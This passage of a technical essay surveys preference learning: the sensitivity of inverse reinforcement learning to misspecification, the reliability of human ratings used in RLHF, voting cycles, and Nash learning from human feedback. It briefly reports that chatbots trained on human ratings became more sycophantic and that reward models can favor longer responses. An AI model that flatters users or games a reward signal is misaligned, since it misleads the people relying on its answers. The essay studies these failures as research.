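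Hong and colleagues show how to construct such a person for any set of recorded actions, provided that actions vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest possible. But the person's bias has to be tailored to the exact data the observer collected, which is unlikely in practice.

They also proved a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising an option's reward must never make a person turn away from it, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. If this holds and only one reward function fits the data best, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model's choice probabilities. (They measure that error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match.)

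A proportionate error can still be serious. In the doughnut example, the inferred gap is wrong by exactly the amount of temptation the model ignores, and the recommendation reverses once this passes 0.85. The constants can also be very large. Suppose a person values each step's reward at 0.95 times the previous step's, while the model assumes 0.99. With two actions and rewards no larger than 1, Hong and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 320, whereas ignoring the doughnut temptation altogether produces a divergence of about 0.26.

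Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who didn't plan far enough ahead or underestimated the chance of slipping. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown reward there was the pad's location.

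Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled play would infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then shifted the observer's model in steps from skilled play toward the imitation. The inferred location became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

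This is good evidence that a closer match to behavior helps, but adding a real bias to a model doesn't always improve the match. Suppose temptation adds 1.5 to the log-odds of taking a doughnut and colleagues' disapproval subtracts 1.5. The two effects cancel, so the plain Boltzmann model infers the right reward by luck. A developer who corrects for temptation but doesn't know about the disapproval will introduce an error of 1.5.

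### Which departures are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors three standard models can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. They counted an error as tolerable if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter criterion, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is sure to meet the weaker standard if and only if the person takes the best action most often in every situation:

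argmax_a π(a | s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*. Q*(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then act optimally. "Argmax" means the action, or actions, with the highest value. The theorem also requires every action to have some chance of being taken, but the exact probabilities don't matter, so the best action could have a probability of 51% or 99%.

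With a temptation of 1.5, the person takes the doughnut most often even though salad is better, which breaks the condition. A temptation of 0.5 doesn't change which option a person with a true gap of 0.35 takes most often. But the guarantee has to cover every reward function the person might have, and someone with a true gap of −0.2, for whom salad is slightly better, would take the doughnut 57% of the time. Even a small temptation therefore misleads the observer about people who are close to indifferent.

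The other two models tolerate less.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies are correct if | Ranking of all policies is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | The best action is always the most common | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | The behavior fits the model for some reward function with the same optimal policies | Only the weight on variety is wrong |

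Maximum causal entropy assumes that people seek reward while keeping their behavior as varied as possible. Suppose one restaurant serves a single dish worth 1, and another serves ten dishes worth 0.9 each. With a weight of 1 on variety, choosing among ten dishes adds a bonus of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the person goes to the second restaurant about 90% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the second restaurant has better food. The two models make the same predictions for a single choice, but when one choice leads to others, confusing them can reverse the inferred ranking of the options.

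These standards treat a reward function as either right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures how far an inferred reward function is from the true one, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1. A wrong β still did no harm, but Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

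Suppose the observer assumes that people value tomorrow's reward at 0.96 of today's. A gain of 96 today followed by a loss of 100 tomorrow is then worth nothing and doesn't affect predicted behavior, so the inferred reward function could contain such pairs at any scale. If the person's real rate is 0.95, a gain of 960,000 followed by a loss of 1,000,000 is worth 10,000, and an assistant maximizing that function on the person's behalf would pursue it. Wrong beliefs about chance cause a similar problem, because a gain if the road is clear and a loss if it is jammed can cancel at one probability but not at another.

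Small errors in the observed behavior can also cause large errors on this scale. Someone who takes the doughnut 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who takes it 49.9% of the time, but under the Boltzmann model they have opposite preferences, so the distance between their inferred rewards is 1, the maximum.

Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification. They criticize Hong and colleagues for comparing reward numbers directly, since doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal but doesn't change which actions are best. They also object that more than one reward function usually fits the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues barely examine whether log-concavity holds in ordinary cases.

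Those criticisms are fair, but Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how strong a preference is, so it treats a mistake about someone who barely cares as just as severe as one about someone who cares a lot. If the person who takes the doughnut 50.1% of the time has β at 1, serving them salad gives them only slightly less reward. The discount example also needs huge rewards that nearly cancel, and an algorithm that favors small or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one is still among them. Their theorems show that the usual methods come with no guarantee, while Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the methods often degrade gradually.

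### Joint inference in language models

More recent work infers preferences and errors together, as Evans and colleagues did, but with language models as the subjects. Researchers can tell a language model what to value and then run thousands of trials. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities. The models then played games with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a public good, help prevent a shared loss or draw on a resource that might run out.

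A low contribution might mean that the model puts little weight on its partner's payoff, or that it failed to look ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated four preference weights (for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment) together with five kinds of error: noisy choice, discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating the last action and lapsing at random.

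The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but individual weights could be far off. When players were told to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the resource game. Estimating preferences and errors together also predicted new choices better than assuming optimal play, whether the preferences assumed for optimal play came from the instructions or from the data. When Abels and colleagues applied a fit from one game unchanged to another, it usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as optimal play based on the instructions.

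These results support modeling errors explicitly when the aim is to predict behavior. They are weaker evidence that the weights are right, since Shah and colleagues' best predictor inferred almost worthless rewards. The instructions are also an imperfect check on the weights, because a language model may not adopt the priorities it is given. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish a unique division between preferences and errors. Like Shah and colleagues, they had to bias their method toward optimality, which they did by giving large errors a low initial probability.

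*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes a weaker assumption, that a person's average regret shrinks as they learn. This may be enough for an assistant that only needs to choose the best action.

### Telling a tolerable error from a dangerous one

For a single choice, an observer can check whether the largest plausible bias exceeds the margin by which one option seems to be preferred. If someone takes the doughnut 70% of the time, the margin is 0.85, so a temptation of 1.5 would reverse the preference. If they take it 90% of the time, the margin is 2.2, and the doughnut would still be ahead by 0.7 after subtracting the same temptation.

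Sometimes the observer can measure the bias by changing the circumstances. Suppose the person who takes the doughnut 70% of the time at the till chooses it only 34% of the time when ordering a day ahead. The size of the effect is the difference in log-odds, 1.5, but calling it temptation still requires a normative assumption.

When one choice leads to another, there is no single margin to check, so an observer can instead repeat the inference with different discount rates, beliefs and biases, and see whether the recommended actions change. It also makes sense to vary the options the person is assumed to have considered, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work showing that a mistake about these can be catastrophic. If every plausible model leads to the same recommended action, the observer doesn't need to know which model is right.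 The comparison should cover any new situation in which the assistant will act.

If the recommendations differ, the observer has to weigh the models against each other. Suppose an assistant gives probability *p* to the temptation of 1.5 and the remaining probability to no bias. The doughnut's expected advantage is 0.85 − 1.5*p*, so the assistant should serve it only if *p* is below about 57%. At 55%, a slight change in confidence would reverse the decision, but the expected loss from choosing wrongly is also small. The actual loss could be larger. It is 0.65 a day if the assistant serves doughnuts and the temptation was real, or 0.85 a day if it serves salad and there was no temptation. That hardly matters for one lunch, but an assistant that orders lunch for years would repeat the mistake every day.

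## What ratings of AI responses measure

The methods for inferring preferences from imperfect behavior all assume that there is a preference to infer. Someone who takes the doughnut 70% of the time likes one lunch better than the other, even if temptation makes it hard to tell which. Chatbot training relies on the same assumption about raters, who score responses they might never otherwise have formed an opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that these scores often reflect no preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine scores from different people.

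### Four kinds of rating

The argument starts from a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse. When researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Converse argued that they had no stable opinion to report. People without a stable opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is offered as an option.

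Ghafouri and colleagues add three other categories. One of them, constructed preferences, comes from Slovic's work on preferences that people form while answering.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Discard it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which depends on what the wording or context brings to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
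| Measurement artifact | Confusion, carelessness or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Use it for training |

A single rating looks the same in all four cases, so a developer has to ask the rater again to tell them apart. Different answers to an identical item suggest a non-attitude, while different answers to a reworded item suggest a constructed preference. If a rater's choice between two responses changes when the responses swap places on the screen, the rater may not be reading carefully. Most training datasets can't support these tests because hardly anyone rates the same response twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that partly could.

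### Identical responses in PRISM

The first is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains 68,371 scores that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. Each person chatted about topics of their own choosing and scored every response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the person.

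Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 contained identical responses. In the other 71, the person was scoring two different responses, almost always to the same prompt, and may have liked one better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs and reports a rate of 54.9%.

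The stronger evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these by hand and judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 (32%) constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. One person typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that just repeated the prompt.

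These 44 cases show that large gaps happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected pairs with a gap of at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers counted a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no preference that would explain it, so we would expect the category to include all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and other small talk, as it did. The other seven non-attitudes involved factual questions. None involved values, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most, and only four of the 44 cases concerned values.

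PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some of the gaps. After the first turn of a conversation, people scored two responses that the same model had generated to the same prompt. If the model wrote the same thing twice, the person saw two copies at once. One of the 44 pairs is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which mentions tips on investing and got scores of 100 and 50. Those copies probably appeared together, since the same exchange is unlikely to occur word for word in two separate conversations. Someone who sees two copies side by side may assume they have to pick a favorite. The gap would then be an artifact of the task, not evidence that the person's opinion changed over time.

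### The same request in different words

The second dataset is PluriHarms, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts are requests someone might send to an AI system, so the data don't directly measure how people rate its responses. No prompt appears twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs with similar wording, which let them compare two scores from the same person in 673 cases. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 35.7% of those cases.

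That figure also overstates the inconsistency. Li and colleagues generated their prompts as variants with graded levels of harm, so some similar prompts should get different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that this was true of four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the second asks for a more graphic version. The clearest inconsistencies in the four pairs were scores that differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction, which happened 7.9% of the time. For example, one person gave the milder cat prompt 100 and the graphic one 6.

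The other three pairs are the real test of wording, and there 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Pair treated as equivalent | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

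The app and reactor pairs have similar shares of large differences but pose different problems for a developer. In the app pair, some people's ratings rose and others' fell, and the averages barely changed, so pooling many raters would remove most of the inconsistency. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, and adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of that gap.

The gap is a mistake only if the two prompts ask for the same thing. One asks how to override the boron controls "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those requests are close, though one person scored them 100 and 0. The two app prompts are less clearly equivalent, because only one includes the words "without exploiting them". In another pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar statement of good intentions as a reason for a lower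 score. They acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that seven pairs are too few to generalize from.

### Whether inconsistent raters shift the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency doesn't cancel out across people. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A safety filter trained on everyone's scores would then be more permissive because of raters whose judgments were unstable.

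The result depends on how they measured consistency. Since nobody scored a prompt twice, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's scores, picked at random

A low ratio is meant to show that a person has a stable view of the theme, but it can also result from strictness. Suppose two people score five prompts on one theme, running from mild to serious, and five harmless prompts on other subjects, all of which they both score 0. On the theme, the strict person gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and the lenient one gives 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100. They rank the prompts in the same order and neither contradicts themselves, yet the strict person's ratio is about 0.03 and the lenient person's is about 1.4. Some of the link between inconsistency and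 leniency may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were.

The 18.6% also overstates how many verdicts change when the less consistent raters are removed. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published figure seems to add the two. Removing the less consistent half changes 17 verdicts, or 11.3%, in a dataset that Li and colleagues filled with borderline cases. That is still enough to matter for a safety filter, but it doesn't show which verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would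 improve, which they call an open question.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured consistency more directly. People compared two responses to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and one of the responses drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

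Two different models fit that figure well. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person has a fixed utility but chooses with some noise. If they pick the response they prefer 80% of the time, two judgments of the same pair agree when both pick it (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or neither does (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which adds up to 68%. In the other model, people have firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which is also 68%. (Both calculations ignore the option of calling the responses about the same.) A single retest can't distinguish a noisy preference from a mixture of firm preferences and non-attitudes, but many repetitions of each pair could.

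People repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". A random utility model predicts a difference in this direction, because noise is less likely to reverse a larger gap in utility. But with so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs.

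Ratings also depend on how people give them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to four models at once, then both score and rank the models. The two methods agreed on the best model 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Position on the screen made little difference, with each of the four positions getting 23% to 29% of first-place rankings.

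General views about AI seem steadier than individual scores. In the same follow-up, 92.0% of people agreed that a statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But people readily endorse what they believe they said earlier. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person who had picked a good explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a poor check on whether they had reasons for them. The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since participants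 could no longer compare the two responses, and some of their explanations matched the one they had originally chosen.

Raters may be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Agreement between raters can still depend on how the instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement from 0.81 to 0.72 (1 is perfect), although the raters said the task was the same.

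### How much the standard model can absorb

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies, including that researchers already have better models of noise, such as versions of Bradley–Terry that give each rater a separate reliability level. They accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. But they object that a noise parameter doesn't distinguish a person with a weak preference from one who has no preference, or from one whose answer depends on the wording. This seems right, although their evidence that unreliable raters tend to be lenient is weaker than they suggest. A richer model could include the effect of wording, but only if researchers varied the wording when they collected the ratings.

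Averaging many ratings can produce stable results, but it may not remove effects that depend on the conditions under which people answer, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements to appear in AI responses, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from each half had a reliability of 0.966 or higher. But both halves used the same questions and the same screen, so any bias these caused would show up in both.

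How well averaging works depends on why people's ratings are inconsistent. If five raters share a preference and each follows it 80% of the time, their majority picks the preferred response 94% of the time. If all five choose at random, the majority's choice is random too. With enough data, a reward model would learn to give two such responses about the same score, which does no harm when nobody prefers either. With limited data, it may learn patterns that aren't there. When Wu randomly swapped half of the labels in a training set, so that they carried no information, the resulting reward model still gave higher scores to longer responses. As it chose from more candidates, its scores for the chosen responses kept rising, but scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not. Swapping half of the labels is an extreme case, and swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one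 percentage point.

Inattention is a simpler explanation than missing preferences. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledged when they released the data that scoring on a slider is demanding and adds noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. The ratings for the reactor prompts support this reply, since careless clicking would be unlikely to move the average 15 points in one direction. The ratings for the greetings don't support it, because a bored rater has little reason to score a greeting carefully.

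Developers could also rely less on human ratings by using answers that a computer can check, or AI judges. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that human judgments remain central to safety training and personalization, and that researchers usually validate AI judges by comparing them with people, which proves little if the people had no preference. AI judges aren't perfectly consistent either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two of them reversed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again. They were almost perfectly consistent on many questions and close to random on others. AI judges can also have stronger biases than people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in the follow-up, it ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2%.

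Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to abandon RLHF. They think the standard model works reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views and face a question that doesn't distort them. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about ratings of political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating task would add only $250 to its cost and be enough to identify people who answer at random.

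Repeating the ratings can't identify people who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting will consistently give comforting responses high scores. In the PRISM follow-up, people gave higher scores to responses that another AI model had graded as more sycophantic, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. Models trained on the original PRISM ratings also became more sycophantic. Yet when the participants described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave, factual accuracy was one of their main requests.

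## When pooled comparisons fit no single reward

Pooled comparisons can be inconsistent even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three people compare the same three chatbot responses. From best to worst, Ana ranks them A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Each person follows a utility function without error. Yet the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

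A reward model has to give each response a single score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another equal the difference between their scores, so the log-odds around the loop must cancel out:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

A two-to-one majority has log-odds of ln 2, so the log-odds from the real votes add up to 3·ln 2, or about 2.08. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score, as with the adviser's three meeting places. More comparisons from the same people wouldn't change this.

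The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the 1780s. It differs from the circular preferences that Tversky looked for in individuals, but pooled data isn't enough to tell the two apart, since raters with noisy circular preferences could produce the same totals. A developer could distinguish them by checking each rater's own comparisons, but standard training combines everyone's comparisons anonymously.

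*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, a pool becomes almost certain to contain a cycle as it grows. This is less serious than it sounds, because even one cycle among thousands of responses counts, and real raters mostly agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one.

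### Scores that follow the average win rate

A reward model still assigns scores when no single set of scores fits the pooled comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, given unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how often they win on average against all the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

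At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must rank the responses by their real average win rates. Ana, Ben and Cleo's three responses each win half the time on average, so they get equal scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this order differs from the order by average utility. Their numbers could describe ten people who ask a chatbot for a dinner recipe.

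| | Chili | Pasta | Toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for six people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for three people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for one person | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate (a tie with itself counts as half) | 57% | 60% | 33% |

Chili has the highest average utility and beats each of the other recipes by six votes to four. But the reward model ranks pasta first, because pasta beats toast by nine to one. The votes contain no cycle, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits them. If chili beats pasta 60% of the time and pasta beats toast 90% of the time, the formula implies that chili beats toast 93% of the time, but chili actually beats toast 60% of the time.

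The ranking also depends on which responses the raters see. Munos, Valko and colleagues proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that when some responses appear more often than others, the scores follow the win rate against that mix. If toast made up less than a quarter of the responses, chili would overtake pasta, even though no rater had changed their mind. Developers often retrain a chatbot in several rounds, and once it has learned to stop suggesting toast, the old reward model no longer reflects the comparisons that raters would now make.

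Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the six chili lovers claimed to prefer toast to pasta, pasta's average win rate would fall to 53% and chili would rank first.

Average utility is a questionable standard for judging these results, since it assumes that a utility of 10 means the same for one person as for another. Even if that is true, comparisons alone aren't enough to work out which response has the higher average. Suppose half of the raters prefer B to A by 3 units and the other half prefer A to B by 1. B is better on average by 1 unit. If the first half prefer B by only 1 unit and the second half prefer A by 3, A is better on average by 1 unit. The votes split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only the votes can determine which response is better on average.

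Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response, independently from one response to the next, and the shape of that variation meets a mild condition. Random utility models make roughly this assumption. The recipe example violates it because people disagree sharply about chili and not at all about toast.

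The Borda count gives less weight to strong preferences because it depends only on where each response falls in a person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while a minority may not learn how to pay for college. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

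### Predicting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input. Differences between raters are one source, and the instruction a rater was following is another. The researchers tested the effect of instructions with a dataset in which half of the labels marked the more helpful of two responses and half marked the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel part of the data so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which instruction applied.

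They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. One trained on both sets of labels did so for 25.1%.

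Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the ratings. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in one version and 20.3% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. The improvement came from the caution of using the bottom of the range, since both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model when they used the average. This caution suits a choice between a helpful answer and a dangerous one, but it would also steer the recipe chatbot away from chili.

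### Coarse and fine representations

Reward models don't score text directly. They first turn each response into an embedding, or list of numbers, and two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues asked how much detail it should preserve. They measured a reward model by its excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts the raters' choices than a model that knows the true share of raters who prefer each response. The excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

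excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ q)]

Here p is the true share of raters who prefer one response to another, and p̃ is the average of that share over all pairs the embedding can't distinguish from this one. The reward model's prediction is q. KL is Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E means the average over prompts and pairs. The first part measures the information a coarse embedding loses. The second measures how far the preferences the embedding preserves are from fitting any single set of scores.

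For Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes, the first part is zero if the embedding distinguishes all three responses. The equal scores predict 50% where the true figure is 67%, so the second part is about 0.057 for each pair. If the embedding confuses A with C, it also hides the cycle, because B beats one of them and loses to the other by the same margin. The second part then falls to zero and the first rises to 0.057.

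Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated raters and three real datasets: people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and comparisons of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). As the embedding grew more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, though for MT-Bench, the only real dataset about chatbots, they write only that this "may be" the case.

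This is weaker evidence against detailed embeddings than it seems. A reward model can always ignore extra detail and keep the scores it had before, so if each embedding preserves everything in the coarser ones and training finds the best scores for each, the total can't rise. Dong and colleagues' theorem shows only that lower limits on the two parts move in opposite directions. Where the total did rise, imperfect fitting is a more likely cause than the cycles. A developer can still use the split to tell whether a better embedding would help or whether the raters' preferences don't fit a single score.

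### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can therefore learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

Without scores, there is nothing to maximize, so they set a different goal. They imagine two players who each choose a policy, which here means a probability for each possible response. Each player's payoff is the chance that a person prefers their response to the other player's. The aim is to find the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

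π* = argmax over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

If both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by switching. The policy wins at least half the time against any other. Wang and colleagues had considered the same goal earlier, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

For the three responses, let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rates are

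- against an opponent that always gives A: a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3
- against one that always gives B: 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3
- against one that always gives C: a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2

These add up to 3/2 whatever the probabilities are, so a policy that gets at least 1/2 in every case must get exactly 1/2 in all three. The first line equals 1/2 only if b = c, and the second only if a = c, so the policy must give each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

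Maximizing a reward can give very different results. Suppose 34% of raters share Ana's ranking, 33% share Ben's and 33% share Cleo's. A now has a slightly higher average win rate than B or C, so a system that only maximized reward would always give A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. If one rater in a hundred switched from Ana's ranking to Ben's, the system would always give B instead. The same switch would barely change the Nash policy, which gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32% with the original percentages. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that their method better reflects the diversity of human preferences.

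In practice, the usual penalty for drifting narrows the contrast. A's score is only about 0.013 higher than B's, so with a penalty weight of 0.1, a system that began by giving each response a third of the time would end up giving A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%. Munos and colleagues add a similar penalty to their method. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, this also ensures there is only one equilibrium.

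The claim about diversity also holds only when there is a cycle. Chili beats both other recipes, so the Nash policy always suggests chili, even though four people in ten hate it. In the college-admissions example, the Nash policy leaves out the Pell Grant if most users prefer answers without it, because win rates don't measure how much anyone cares.

Even in a cycle, the Nash policy is fairer to the raters but doesn't give them better responses on average. If the system always gives A, Ana gets her first choice, Cleo her second and Ben his third. If it gives each response a third of the time, each of them gets their first, second and third choices equally often. A system that knew who it was talking to could give all three their first choice every time, but it would have to learn who wants what. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues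 that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify different types of rater, and that you need rankings of three or more responses.

Finding the equilibrium for a real language model requires approximation because there are too many possible responses to list. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the model writes a response, and the preference model compares it with one from an opponent that blends the current model with the original. The result serves as the reward for the next update. Munos and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm converges to the equilibrium.

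Munos and colleagues tested the practical version of their method on text summarization, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best of six settings to a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time, and the worst only 28.4% of the time. They write that the experiment illustrates how to use the method and doesn't aim to show that it is superior.

### Separating a ranking from a cycle

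A preference model that reads two responses together is slow when there are many to compare, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe a faster approach, which an earlier team introduced as the General Preference Model. It reads each response once, turns it into a vector v, and calculates the log-odds that people prefer y to y′ as

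s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

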